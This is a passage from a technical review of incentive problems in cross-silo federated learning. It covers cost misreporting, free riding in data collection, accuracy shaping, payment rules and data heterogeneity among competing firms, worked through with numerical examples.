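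To discourage participants from misreporting their costs, the mechanism adds a contest. Each participant pays an amount equal to its gain from the project, and the server randomly assigns participants to groups of three. In each group, the participant with the middle reported cost wins three times the average payment of the other participants. The losers end up as well off as if they had trained alone. A participant that believes its cost is typical is most likely to win if it reports that cost truthfully.

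The whole argument depends on the paper's assumption that participants know nothing about one another's costs, so that each thinks its own is as likely to be above another's as below it. A carmaker that knows its data are unusually expensive to collect would do better to report a more typical figure. But competitors often know roughly how their costs compare. The contest also needs at least three competitors, so it can't work in a duopoly.

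Bornstein and colleagues tested the mechanism with 16 participants on two standard image collections and with 10 on photographs of skin lesions. Participants did best when they reported their true costs, and in the skin-lesion test their average loss was nearly 66% lower than with training alone. But the researchers drew the competing reports in the contest at random around each participant's true cost, so the tests can't show what happens when a participant's true cost isn't typical.

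### What a server or partner can check

The mechanism leads participants to report their costs truthfully, but not how much data they used. Bornstein and colleagues' server must already know that amount to set the fine. A server can test whether an upload improves the shared model, which would expose a firm that sent nothing useful. It would have more trouble telling a firm that trained on 28 units from one that trained on 35, especially late in training, when either amount changes the model little.

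*Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* assumes that the server knows these amounts because it uses them as weights in the average, and proposes trusted hardware to verify them. This hardware can run the agreed program inside a firm's computer and confirm how many records the program processed, but it can't reveal records that the firm never loaded. A partner could therefore check that a firm contributed 27 units, but not whether it holds 100 units or 150.

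This matters for the bargain over fractions, because Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that each firm knows the size of the other's dataset. If firm 1 holds 100 units and firm 2 holds 50, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, firm 1 must share 27 units. If firm 1 claimed to hold 120, firm 2's data would seem less valuable to firm 1, which would then have to share only about 18. Firm 2 could not detect the lie by counting the units it received. Firm 2 cannot gain from a similar lie, because it must share everything it claims to hold, and claiming less would reduce what it receives.

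The firms could hire an auditor to estimate how much data each one holds, then sign a contract requiring each to contribute a fixed number of records, which hardware can verify. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes rules for spending a limited audit budget where it does the most good. In its model, there are tipping points at which a small change in the strength of sanctions makes many participants leave at once.

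## When the pool holds less data than firms would gather alone

In every calculation so far, the firms already owned a fixed amount of data. Often, though, a firm still has to pay for its data, for example by hiring people to drive test cars or mark pedestrians in the footage. The firm then decides how much to gather as well as how much to contribute, and a shared model gives it a reason to gather less, because it can benefit from data that others have paid for. The pool may therefore be smaller than the total the firms would have gathered separately. If the firms compete, it may even be smaller than what one of them would have gathered alone.

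### What a firm gathers alone

Karimireddy and colleagues begin with a single firm that pays c for each data point and earns its model's accuracy minus the cost of its data. With m points, the accuracy is

a − 2√(k/m)

or zero where this is negative. Here a is the best accuracy that any amount of data could achieve, and k measures how hard the task is. The expression is a simplified version of a theoretical guarantee on accuracy, so it gives a plausible shape for the learning curve but doesn't come from measurements.

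One more point adds √k/m^(3/2) to the accuracy. The firm keeps gathering until this equals c, which happens at

m* = k^(1/3) / c^(2/3)

A firm whose data cost eight times as much therefore gathers a quarter as many points.

For example, three firms pay 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 per data point, with k = 1 and a = 0.95. A cost of 0.001 equals what a firm earns from a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Training alone, the firms gather about 100, 63 and 40 data points, or 203 in all. Their models reach accuracies of 75%, 70% and 63%, and after data costs the firms earn 0.65, 0.57 and 0.47.

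If data are too expensive, a firm does better to gather none. At the best amount, m*, its profit is a − 3(kc)^(1/3), so the project is worthwhile only if

c ≤ a³/(27k)

The accuracy formula also has to give a positive value, which requires more than 4k/a² data points. The paper instead gives the minimum as 4a²/k, which falls as the task gets harder, and the cost limit as a³/(3k). Neither follows from the paper's profit function. The printed cost limit is nine times too high, at 0.286 instead of 0.032 in this example. A firm with a unit cost of 0.1 would be below the printed limit, but its best positive amount of data is under five points, which would cost 0.46 and give an accuracy of about 2%.

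### Only the cheapest collector contributes

If the three firms instead train one model that everyone who joins can download, each firm still pays for its own points but gets the accuracy of the whole pool. Firm 1, which has the lowest cost, gathers 100 points as before. At that size, one more point adds 0.001 to the accuracy, less than the 0.002 or 0.004 it would cost the others, so they gather nothing. Neither could contribute in any other equilibrium, because as long as another point was worth 0.002 to firm 2, firm 1 would keep gathering at 0.001.

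This is Theorem 3.4 of the paper. The pool holds exactly what the lowest-cost firm would have gathered alone, and all of it comes from that firm. Total data collection falls by half, from 203 points to 100. (If several firms share the lowest cost, the theorem's argument settles the total but not who gathers it.)

Karimireddy and colleagues call this "catastrophic" free riding, but it raises the three firms' combined profit from 1.70 to 2.15. Firm 1 still earns 0.65, while firms 2 and 3 now earn 0.75 each because they get a better model without paying for data. Oddly, the firm best at collecting data now earns the least. No firm trains on less data than it would have used alone, and the 203 points they would have gathered separately would have been split among three models.

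Each point that firm 1 adds improves three models, but firm 1 counts only the improvement to its own. If it counted all three, it would gather about 208 points and combined profit would rise to 2.23.

The shortfall matters more when no firm could afford the project alone. Suppose the unit costs are 0.035, 0.04 and 0.045, all just above the limit of 0.032. No firm gathers data alone or in the pool, because the firm with the lowest unit cost would still have to pay for everything. Yet 19 points gathered by that firm would cost 0.68 and be worth 1.49 to the three firms together. Companies often form joint projects to share a cost that is too high for one of them, but plain federated learning gives these firms no way to share it.

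Karimireddy and colleagues apply the theorem to a law that would make developers of self-driving cars share their data. If the developers respond by collecting less, each could end up training on about as much data as before, instead of the much larger dataset the government might have hoped for. This applies to data that developers pay to collect. Records that customers' cars generate in ordinary use would keep arriving, although someone would still have to pay to label them.

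### Competition shrinks the pool further

The participants in that model don't compete. To show what competition adds, this section extends the paper by Meng and colleagues to a case it doesn't cover, keeping its demand equations and price competition but making data costly. The two firms are now identical, start with no data and pay c for each unit. If they federate, data improve a car only through the shared model.

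In the profit formula derived earlier, one more unit of data raises the square bracket by (2 − γ²)f′ when the firm trains alone and by (2 − γ² − γ)f′ when the unit goes into the pool. Only the sign of this change mattered when data were free, and both firms contributed everything, but its size also matters when data have a price.

At γ = 0.5, the two factors are 1.75 and 1.25. For two firms with the same quality V, the formula then gives the profit from one more unit as

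0.415 × V × f′ when training alone

0.296 × V × f′ in the pool

Suppose each car starts at a quality of 20, f(x) = √x, and a unit of data costs 0.622. Alone, each firm stops at 100 units, where its car has a quality of 30, f′ is 0.05, and one more unit would bring in 0.622, the same as its cost. In the pool, the gain from one more unit equals its cost at a total of about 39 units, where quality is 26.25 and f′ is 0.08. The pool therefore holds less than half of what either firm would have gathered alone, and about a fifth of the 200 units they would have gathered in total.

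The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of competition, with the firms splitting the pool's cost equally.

| γ | Data each firm gathers alone | Data in the whole pool | Quality alone | Quality pooled | Each firm's profit alone | Each firm's profit pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 167 | 223 |
| 0.3 | 121 | 73 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 104 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 39 | 30.0 | 26.25 | 71 | 90 |
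| 0.7 | 83 | 16 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 37 | 55 |

The first row, without competition, repeats the result of Karimireddy and colleagues. The pool equals the amount one firm would gather alone, and the firms split the cost equally. As soon as the products compete, the pool drops below that amount, and both cars are worse than they would have been without the project. The same happens if the firms commit to quantities instead of prices. At γ = 0.5, each firm would then gather 109 units alone, but the pool would hold 48.

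Both firms still earn more in the pool than they would alone. At γ = 0.5, a firm that trains alone takes in 133 from sales and spends 62 on data. In the pool it takes in only 102 but spends 12, so its profit rises from 71 to 90. A firm that trains alone gathers data partly to win customers from its rival. When both firms do this, they spend the money without winning any customers from each other. A shared model can't give either firm an advantage over the other, so this reason to spend disappears.

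Only the total of 39 is fixed, not each firm's share, because both firms stop gathering data when the pool reaches the same size. One firm could gather all 39 while the other free-rides. The first would then earn 78 and the second 102, so even the firm that gathers all the data would make more profit than it would alone.

Customers are worse off because the price of a car falls from 10 to 8.75 but its quality falls by three times as much. Each firm sells 11.7 cars instead of 13.3, and consumer surplus drops from about 267 to 204. The firms together gain about 38, which is less than the roughly 62 that customers lose. Meng and colleagues proved that customers always gain when firms federate, but the firms in their model hold fixed amounts of data. The result no longer holds when the project changes how much data the firms collect.

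The calculation holds only if data reach cars solely through the pool. If one firm could secretly buy another 81 units and fine-tune its own copy of the model on them without any loss in value, it would raise its profit from 90 to 97. Its rival would have the same incentive, and with perfect fine-tuning both would end up contributing nothing and gathering 100 units each, so the firms' ability to cheat each other would protect customers.

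### The same problem in joint research

Economists studied this problem long before federated learning existed, in companies that do research together and then compete. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d’Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyses two firms that sell identical products. The firms choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's unit cost, and some of the benefit spills over to the rival.

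Suppose the market price is 170 minus total output, each firm's unit cost starts at 100, and x units of research cost x². Let σ be the share of a firm's cost reduction that its rival also gets. In their formulas, a firm that chooses its research separately does

70(2 − σ) / [9 − (2 − σ)(1 + σ)]

units, and one that chooses jointly with its rival, to maximise their combined profit, does

70(1 + σ) / [9 − (1 + σ)²]

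| σ | Research per firm, chosen separately | Fall in unit cost | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 28 | 56 |

Firms that choose their research jointly do less of it than firms that choose separately when little spills over, because they stop trying to take sales from each other. They do more when a lot spills over, because they count the benefit to both. The two effects balance at a spillover of σ = 0.5. In an erratum, D’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking for small spillovers, where full competition brings research closer to the level best for society than the other arrangements they compare.

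The erratum also interprets σ = 1 as perfect communication inside a joint venture, for example through shared laboratories. The bottom left of the table therefore describes a venture whose firms share all their results but set their own research budgets. Each firm does half as much research as it would without spillovers, but unit costs still fall by 20. Customers neither gain nor lose, and the firms save three quarters of their research spending.

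This outcome is milder than the one for pooled data, where quality falls, because the models combine two firms' efforts differently. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin add up the results of each firm's research, so two laboratories can reach a cost reduction of 20 by spending 200 in total, while a single laboratory would have to spend 400. In effect, the second laboratory starts again with the easy discoveries but never repeats any of the first one's. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) finds that this model and one by Kamien, Muller and Zang conflict on important conclusions, and argues that D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1988 model is questionable when spillovers are large. Kamien, Muller and Zang add up the firms' spending first and apply diminishing returns to the total. Their model is the better guide here because a data pool works the same way, with f applied to R₁ +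 R₂.

Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, restate an earlier result for an industry where research lowers costs. If all the firms share everything they learn and also set their research budgets together, prices are lower and profits higher than if they do only one of these things or neither. Two identical car makers with the numbers used above (γ = 0.5, unit cost 0.622) show the same pattern:

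| | Each firm chooses its own amount | The firms choose the amount together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 100 units each, quality 30, profit 71 | 39 units each, quality 26.25, profit 78 |
| One shared model | 39 units in all, quality 26.25, profit 90 | 331 units in all, quality 38.2, profit 113 |

The top right cell describes a pact to limit data collection, under which the firms share nothing and gather equal amounts. The pact gives customers exactly the same car as a shared model with separate budgets, but at twice the cost. In both cases, more data can't put one firm ahead of the other, so each firm gathers data only while a general rise in quality is worth the expense to it.

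In the bottom right cell, the firms count each unit's benefit to both of them when choosing how much data to gather. They gather 331 units and consumer surplus is 432, compared with 200 units and a surplus of 267 when they train alone. So pooling data can hurt customers or help them a great deal, depending on whether the firms also agree on how much to gather.

Competition authorities may worry that firms that plan their research together might start planning output together too. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted in 1988 that American and European rules allowed firms to share the costs and results of research. In the example with perfect spillovers, a venture that chose both research and output would raise research further, from 28 to 35 units per firm, and cut total sales from 84 to 70.

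### A better model only for those who contribute more

The organiser of a project can also reward firms for contributing more data without paying them. Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which the server returns a more accurate model to participants that contribute more. The server can lower a model's accuracy by training it on only part of the data or by adding noise to it.

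Let acc(m) be the accuracy of a model trained on m points, and let m* be the amount a firm would gather alone. A firm that contributes m points at a unit cost of c receives a model with accuracy

acc(m) if m is at most m*

acc(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*) if m is between m* and an upper limit, m_max

acc(total pool) if m is m_max or more

In the first range, the firm gets only what its own data would give it, and it gathers m* points anyway. Beyond m*, an extra point would normally add less than its cost, c. The server makes up the difference from the other firms' data, so that each extra point adds c + ε, where ε is a tiny bonus. This continues up to m_max, the number of points at which the firm's model is as good as the whole pool allows.

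For firm 1 in the three-firm example, m* is 100 points, which give its model an accuracy of 75%. Each further point adds 0.1 percentage points, so accuracy reaches 80% at 150 points and 85.5% at about 205, when the firm gets the full model. Firms 2 and 3 reach their limits at about 141 and 95 points. The pool holds 441 points, more than twice what the firms would gather alone and over four times what they put into a plain pool.

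The threat of receiving a weakened model is enough to make every firm give its maximum in equilibrium, so every firm receives the full model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other scheme without payments draws more data while leaving each participant at least as well off as it would be alone.

The scheme gets this much data by taking the whole gain from cooperation away from the firms. In equilibrium,

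acc(total pool) − c × m_max = acc(m*) − c × m*

so each firm earns exactly what it would have earned alone, apart from the tiny bonus. In the example that is 0.65, 0.57 and 0.47, a combined 1.70, compared with 2.15 in the plain pool. The last point in the pool adds only about 0.0001 to the accuracy of each model but costs between 0.001 and 0.004. The researchers accept this, because they want as much data as possible and expect the gain to reach the people who use the models. That makes sense for a regulator who wants safer cars. A group of firms setting up a project for its own benefit would hardly choose it, and a firm that is indifferent between joining and staying out may well stay out.

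Accuracy shaping can also get firms to contribute data when none would gather any alone. With unit costs of 0.035, 0.04 and 0.045, firms gather about 51 data points under accuracy shaping, but none when training alone or in a plain pool. However, nobody contributing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects no data from the others gains nothing by contributing first. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the organiser commit some data of its own to get the project started.

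The server needs to know each firm's cost of collecting data to calculate m* and the slope. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that outsiders can estimate the cost of an hour's driving. They also argue that the scheme doesn't discourage firms from finding cheaper ways to collect data, since a firm with lower costs still earns more. If firms can hide their costs, the server can offer terms that lead firms to reveal them, but it must then leave the firms some of the gain. The scheme also ignores competition. A firm that cares how accurate its rival's car is will weigh a contribution differently from one that cares only about its own accuracy.

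### Payments that draw too much data, and payments that don't

A project can use money to reward data without weakening anyone's model. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) compare two payment rules in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* and ask whether, under each, every participant does at least as well as it would by training alone. In their model, when all data are equally useful to everyone, accuracy is 1 − 1/(m + 1)^β, where m is the size of the pool and a higher β means accuracy rises faster as the pool grows. Participants bear a cost for each data point they contribute and don't compete with one another.

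One rule is based on the Shapley value, which Huang and colleagues used to divide revenue. It is the value a participant adds to the pool, averaged over the possible orders of joining. Payments raise or lower each participant's benefit until it equals this average. The rule reflects a natural idea of fairness, but it leads participants to contribute too much data. An extra data point is very valuable when a participant joins first, because there are few others. The average includes that case even though the actual pool is already large.

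With three identical participants, β = 0.5 and a cost of 0.001 per data point, the group does best with about 130 points, or 43 each. At that size, one more point from a participant is worth 0.0010 to the group, exactly its cost. The same point would have been worth 0.0018 if the participant had joined second, and 0.0051 if it had joined first. The Shapley rule credits the participant with the average of these three values, about 0.0026, which is more than the point's cost, so all three keep gathering.

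| Arrangement | Total data gathered | Combined benefit, minus the cost of data |
|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 186 | 2.44 |
| Shared model, no payments | 62 | 2.56 |
| Shared model, Shapley payments | 250 | 2.56 |
| Shared model, most efficient amount | 130 | 2.61 |

In this example, Shapley payments quadruple the pool but leave the participants about as well off as they were without payments. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the rule never produces the efficient amount when all participants contribute some but not all of their data, and that identical participants always gather too much in total. Efficiency here includes only the participants' own benefits and costs, so some of the extra data may be worth having if customers also gain from a better model.

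The other rule, called the externality mechanism, adapts an older method for paying for public goods. For each point in the pool, each participant pays what one more point is worth to it, and the project reimburses participants for the cost of the data they contribute. At 130 points, one more point is worth 0.00033 to each of the three participants. Together they would pay 0.001 for that point, which equals its cost, so 130 points is the efficient amount.

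To find these prices, each participant proposes a contribution for everyone and a price for everyone's data, under rules that prevent participants from influencing the prices they face. When the participants are identical, the payments cancel out under either rule. Their behaviour still changes because they would receive or owe money if they contributed a different amount.

The three firms with unequal costs show what happens when money does move. The theorem on participation assumes that everyone contributes, so it doesn't cover this case, but the same prices still work:

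| Arrangement | Data from firms 1, 2 and 3 | Accuracy of their models | Profits of firms 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100, 63, 40 | 75%, 70%, 63% | 0.65, 0.57, 0.47 |
| Plain pool | 100, 0, 0 | 75% | 0.65, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Accuracy shaping | 205, 141, 95 | 85.5% | 0.65, 0.57, 0.47 |
| Externality prices | 208, 0, 0 | 81% | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 |

Firm 1 gathers all the data, at a cost of 0.208, and each firm pays a third of it. Having a single contributor is not a problem here, because it is the cheapest way to collect the data and the other firms now pay firm 1 their share. Firms 2 and 3 would prefer the plain pool, where firm 1 covered the whole cost and they earned slightly more, but they still earn far more than they would alone.

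When some participants' data are more useful than others', the two rules also differ in who gains from taking part. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that externality payments leave everyone at least as well off as training alone, provided that nobody's data harm anyone else's model. Shapley payments don't guarantee this. In the paper's numerical examples, a participant whose data greatly help another, but who gets little useful data in return, can do worse under Shapley payments than alone. But externality payments are less fair by the Shapley standard. In one example, they gave one participant 80% of its Shapley value and another 139%.

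They also ran a small simulation with handwritten digits, in which three participants held 400 images each. When data were cheap, everyone took part under both rules. At ten times the cost, some participants would have left under Shapley payments, and total welfare was higher under externality payments. The departures are surprising because the images were evenly spread, and in theory identical participants never lose under the Shapley rule. Measured accuracy may not follow the smooth formula in the proof, which might explain the departures, but three runs per setting are too few to tell.

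The externality mechanism needs at least three participants who benefit from each contributor's data, so it doesn't work for a duopoly. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest that so few firms might negotiate directly. The two identical car makers would need only a simple contract in which each pays half the cost of every unit in the pool, whoever gathers it. A unit then costs each firm 0.311 instead of 0.622, and both want the pool to grow to 331 units, the amount that maximises their combined profit. The firms pay for the data before they set prices, so the contract doesn't weaken price competition the way sharing revenue does. But each firm must be able to check the other's invoices, because a firm that overstates its costs by 10 collects an extra 5 from its rival.

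## When firms' data differ and the shared model is worse than a firm's own

In the calculations so far, a record improves the shared model by the same amount whichever firm supplies it, and both firms benefit equally. In practice, a rival's records may repeat a firm's own, describe customers the firm doesn't have, or contain noise that the rival added to protect privacy. The number of records then overstates how much the pool helps the firm. The shared model can be worse than the one the firm would train alone, even when every firm contributes all its data.

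### What a rival's records are worth

The simplest learning task is to estimate an average. Suppose two carmakers each want to know the average energy their own customers use per trip, and each has records of 20 trips. Energy use has a variance of 10 from trip to trip. An average over n trips then has an expected squared error of 10/n, which is 0.5 for a firm that uses only its own 20 trips.

Federated averaging weights each firm by its number of records, so the shared estimate is the plain average of all 40. Its value to firm 1 depends on what firm 2's records contain:

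| Firm 2's 20 records | Error for firm 1 | Number of firm 1's own records that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of customers, no overlap | 0.25 | 40 |
| Half of them repeat firm 1's records | 0.375 | 27 |
| Firm 2 has added noise with a variance of 30 | 0.625 | 16 |
| Different customers (variance of 1 between firms) | 0.75 | 13 |

Two firms' records might overlap because both bought some from the same supplier. If the pool holds 30 different trips but the average counts ten of them twice, the average is only about as accurate as one that counts 27 different trips once each. The server can't easily correct the double counting because it never sees the records.

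With the noisy records, firm 1 would do better on its own. A server with information about the noise could give each noisy record a quarter of the weight of a clean one, which would reduce the error to 0.4.

### Where pooling starts to hurt

The last row comes from a formula that Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derived for participants who want a low error on their own data and don't compete. Each firm's true average is a random draw, and a firm doesn't know whether its customers are typical. Let μ be the variance of records within a firm and τ the variance of the true averages between firms. If the firms hold n₁ and n₂ records, firm 1's expected error in the shared project is

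μ/(n₁ + n₂) + 2τ[n₂/(n₁ + n₂)]²

The first term is sampling error, which falls as the pool grows. The second arises because the shared estimate is partly based on firm 2's customers, whose average has a weight of n₂/(n₁ + n₂). The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2τ.

When μ = 10, τ = 1 and each firm has n records, a firm's error is 10/n if it trains alone and 5/n + 0.5 if it joins the project. The last column of the table is for a personalised model, explained below.

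| Records per firm | Alone | Shared | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.095 |

The lines cross at n = μ/τ, which is 10 here. For M firms with n records each, the shared error is

[μ/n + (M − 1)τ] / M

This is a weighted average of τ and the error a firm has alone, μ/n. Each new partner moves the error closer to τ, which helps a firm whose own error is above τ and hurts one whose error is below it. When ten firms pool their data, the error falls from 2 to 1.1 if each has 5 records, but rises from 0.5 to 0.95 if each has 20.

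When two firms hold different amounts, the formula implies that both errors fall if

2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) < μ/τ

and both rise if the left side is larger. So two firms always agree about whether pooling improves their models, though they may be affected very unequally. With 8 and 100 records, the left side is 14.8, and pooling raises the larger firm's error only from 0.100 to 0.104. The smaller firm's error goes from 1.25 to 1.81, because the shared estimate mostly describes the other firm's customers. In the earlier sections, the firm with less data had the most to gain from a better model. Here it has the most to lose from a biased one.

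Three firms can disagree about whom to pool with. In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg, two firms hold 5 records each and one holds 25. A small firm's error is 2 alone, 1.5 with the other small firm and 1.72 with the large one, so it does better in a pool of 10 records than in a pool of 30. The large firm's error is 0.40 alone, 0.39 with one small partner and 0.41 with both. In the only stable arrangement, the small firms pool with each other and the large firm trains alone. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), Donahue and Kleinberg use the same model to study how far stable groupings fall short of the best one.

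The results also hold for linear regression when each firm has many more records than the model has coefficients. A neural network can behave quite differently, as the experiments below show.

### Personalised models

A firm can mix the shared estimate with its own. Local fine-tuning serves much the same purpose. When each firm has 20 records, the best mix gives the partner's average a weight of one sixth, compared with one half in the shared estimate. The error is then 0.42, lower than the error of either the shared estimate or the firm's own.

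The crossing point therefore disappears. A firm that chooses its weights well never expects to do worse than it would alone, because it can always give the partner's data a weight of zero. Using the partner's data cuts the firm's error by 33% when it has 5 records of its own, 17% when it has 20 and about 5% when it has 100. This assumes the firm has a fair idea of μ and τ.

Even with personalisation, an extra partner can raise a firm's error. In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three firms hold 30 records each and a fourth holds 300. A small firm's error is 0.333 alone, 0.278 in a group of the three small firms, and 0.280 if the large firm joins too. The large firm dominates the average, and a small firm can choose only how much weight to give that average as a whole. If a firm could weight each partner's model separately, its error with all four would fall to 0.269, and an extra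 partner would never raise its error. But each firm would then need to see its partners' individual models, and rivals may be less willing to reveal those than an average.

### Differences that help

Averages are a pessimistic case because the two firms need different answers to the same question. Sometimes firms need the same answers but face different situations. In an example adapted from *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, firm 1's cars drive on snow 98% of the time and on dry roads 2% of the time, and firm 2's cars do the reverse. Both firms need software that handles both surfaces, and the right way to brake on snow is the same for both firms.

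Suppose one labelled record of each situation is enough. If each firm contributes one record, the pool covers both situations with 96% probability. Firm 1 alone would need about 50 records, on average, to get one of a dry road. Here pooling is worthwhile because the firms' data differ.

The firms may still fail to do it. If firm 2 contributes nothing, firm 1 gathers the 50 or so records itself because it needs a working product. Neither firm can then cut its own costs by changing its contribution, so this wasteful outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The paper proves that some cases have no equilibrium in which every firm contributes a fixed amount. In others, even the best equilibrium costs more than the cheapest joint plan, by a factor that grows without limit as the required error falls.

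The paper also reports a test on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The researchers kept the training set's size fixed and varied how much of it came from one participant's own data. They repeated this 100 times for each size, and the participant's error fell steadily as its own share rose. A partner's record can therefore be useful, but less so than one of the firm's own.

### Relevance weights and harmful data

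Alkarmi and colleagues put this into a single formula. Firm j's data count for firm i at a rate w_ij, and a firm's own data count fully. If the firms contribute s₁ and s₂, the accuracy formula used earlier becomes, for firm 1,

1 − 1/(s₁ + w₁₂s₂ + 1)^β

If w₁₂ is 0.5 and w₂₁ is 0.8 for the carmakers with 64 and 36 units, the pool of 100 units is worth 82 to firm 1 and about 87 to firm 2. Weights can also exceed 1, for example when a firm's own records are mostly routine and its partner's are not. If w₁₂ is −0.5, the pool is worth 46 to firm 1, less than its own 64.

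The formula simplifies by treating the weights as fixed. In the mean-estimation example, each of a partner's records is worth about +0.33 when both firms hold 5 records and about −0.33 when both hold 20, so the partner goes from useful to harmful even though its customers haven't changed.

Alkarmi and colleagues explain that a weight might be negative because, for example, hospitals follow different clinical protocols, organisations label the same thing in incompatible ways, or a participant adds noise for privacy. They then ask whether payments would keep a harmful participant in the project. Under the externality prices described earlier, a participant gains from joining only if its data help the others on balance, provided that everyone contributes some but not all of their data and that the pool as a whole doesn't harm the participant. One that does net harm has to pay for it and would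 rather train alone, which is what the group should want. Shapley payments are less reliable. In a test with four participants, one stayed even though its data mildly harmed the others, because the payments also compensated it for the harm their data did to its own model.

Competition, which their model leaves out, makes negative weights a bigger problem, because a firm may profit from damaging its rival's model. Under the price competition used in the earlier sections, a firm that contributes such data gains both because its own car gets better and because its rival's gets worse. The rival can protect itself only by leaving the federation, personalising the model or persuading the server to ignore the harmful updates.

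### Similar data often belong to close rivals

Colin-Mourre and colleagues point out that firms usually find each other's data useful when they serve overlapping customers, which makes them direct competitors. A firm looking for a partner may therefore have to choose between relevant data from a rival and less relevant data from a firm it doesn't compete with. Their own model assumes the extreme case, in which all the firms' data come from the same distribution.

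Differences in data don't necessarily make the larger firm more reluctant to join a rival. Suppose a car's quality rises in proportion to the fall in squared error. In the mean-estimation formula, the smaller firm's gain divided by the larger firm's is then (n₁/n₂)², where n₁ and n₂ are the larger and smaller firms' numbers of records. In the earlier analysis, this ratio determined whether the larger firm would join, and it doesn't depend on τ. With 9 and 6 records, the larger firm joins as long as γ is below about 0.68, whether the firms' customers are identical or differ with τ = 1. But that difference reduces both firms' gains by 72%, so a modest cost of running the project could stop it.

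### An incumbent and a newcomer

In *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024) studied competition between an incumbent and an entrant whose data differ. As in Hotelling's model, customers sit along a line between the two firms and prefer the nearer one, other things being equal. In the first period, only the incumbent sells. In the second, the entrant arrives, the two firms decide whether to train together, and then they compete on price. Each customer buys at most once and, unlike the incumbent, doesn't think ahead.

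To get realistic accuracies, the researchers trained models on the CIFAR-10 photographs, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images. In the comparison below, each firm had 5,000 photographs, and the researchers varied how much the mix of classes differed between firms.

| Photographs | Mix of classes at the two firms | Incumbent alone | Entrant alone | Shared model |
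|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 60.8% | 57.6% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 39.2% | 48.2% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Almost separate | 43.3% | 33.5% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same | 19.0% | 17.9% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Almost separate | 16.9% | 14.3% | 21.0% |

The shared model got worse as the firms' data differed more, but it still beat both firms' own models every time. The scores suggest that the test images came from all the classes, which favours pooling because a firm that has rarely seen a truck can learn about trucks from its partner, as in the example with snow and dry roads. Each average comes from only three runs, which in some cases differed by several percentage points.

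When the researchers put these accuracies into their market model, the firms trained together in every case with photographs and in none with skin images. Pooling improved the incumbent's accuracy on skin images by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points, too little to make up for a stronger competitor. The result for skin images depends on how much customers care about accuracy. If a perfect model were worth only as much to a customer as the whole length of the line, each firm would serve the customers nearest to it and the two would hardly compete, so pooling would be profitable on skin images as well.

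Huang and colleagues also found that differing data can lead the incumbent to delay selling. In the "very different" case on CIFAR-10, pooling raises the incumbent's accuracy from 39% to 57%. The incumbent sets a first-period price so high that nobody buys, then sells the better service in the second period. This is safe only because customers can't buy from another firm in the first period.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic data

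Firms can also reduce the differences in their data by generating artificial examples of whatever they lack. In a model by Nguyen and colleagues, each firm decides how many to generate. It earns money when the shared model improves, pays for the computing, and suffers a loss when it contributes more than its rivals. This loss is larger when competition is more intense. The firm generates data until the benefit, minus the competitive loss, no longer covers the cost of another example. If the competitive loss is larger than the benefit from the start, it generates none.

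Each of the ten simulated firms had 50 to 150 real images and could generate up to 24,000 synthetic ones. The researchers measured how training error fell with more data on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The next table shows how much the firms' combined payoff rose, in the model's own units, compared with a project without synthetic data or competition.

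| Setting | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | 51 | 81 | 404 |
| Strong competition | 18 | 33 | 306 |
| Data fairly similar | 30 | 50 | 306 |
| Data very different | 47 | 74 | 510 |

The first two rows use a moderate difference in data, and the last two use moderate competition. Strong competition cut the gain by 65%, 60% and 24% and led firms to generate less synthetic data. When the firms' data differed more, firms generated more synthetic data and gained more from doing so, but their combined payoff still fell because the synthetic data offset only part of the harm from those differences.

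The firms chose to generate few images. The highest average was 275 per firm, on CIFAR-100. When the researchers made every firm generate the full 24,000, the computing costs exceeded the benefits in every setting.

The error curves are measured, but the revenues and the strength of competition are assumed. The direction of the competition effect is also assumed, because the payoff formula penalises a firm for contributing more than its rivals. The simulations show how large the effect is for the chosen numbers. An earlier version of the project, *A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (2025), found that stronger competition went with more synthetic data. The researchers have since rewritten the formulas for competition and compensation, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on how competition is modelled.

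### Partners from outside the market

Firms can avoid much of the conflict by pooling with firms that sell elsewhere. Suppose firm 1 has 5 trip records and two possible partners, also with 5 each. Pooling with a direct rival that has the same kind of customers would cut firm 1's error from 2 to 1. Pooling with a firm that sells in a different country, and whose customers differ with τ = 1, would cut it only to 1.5.

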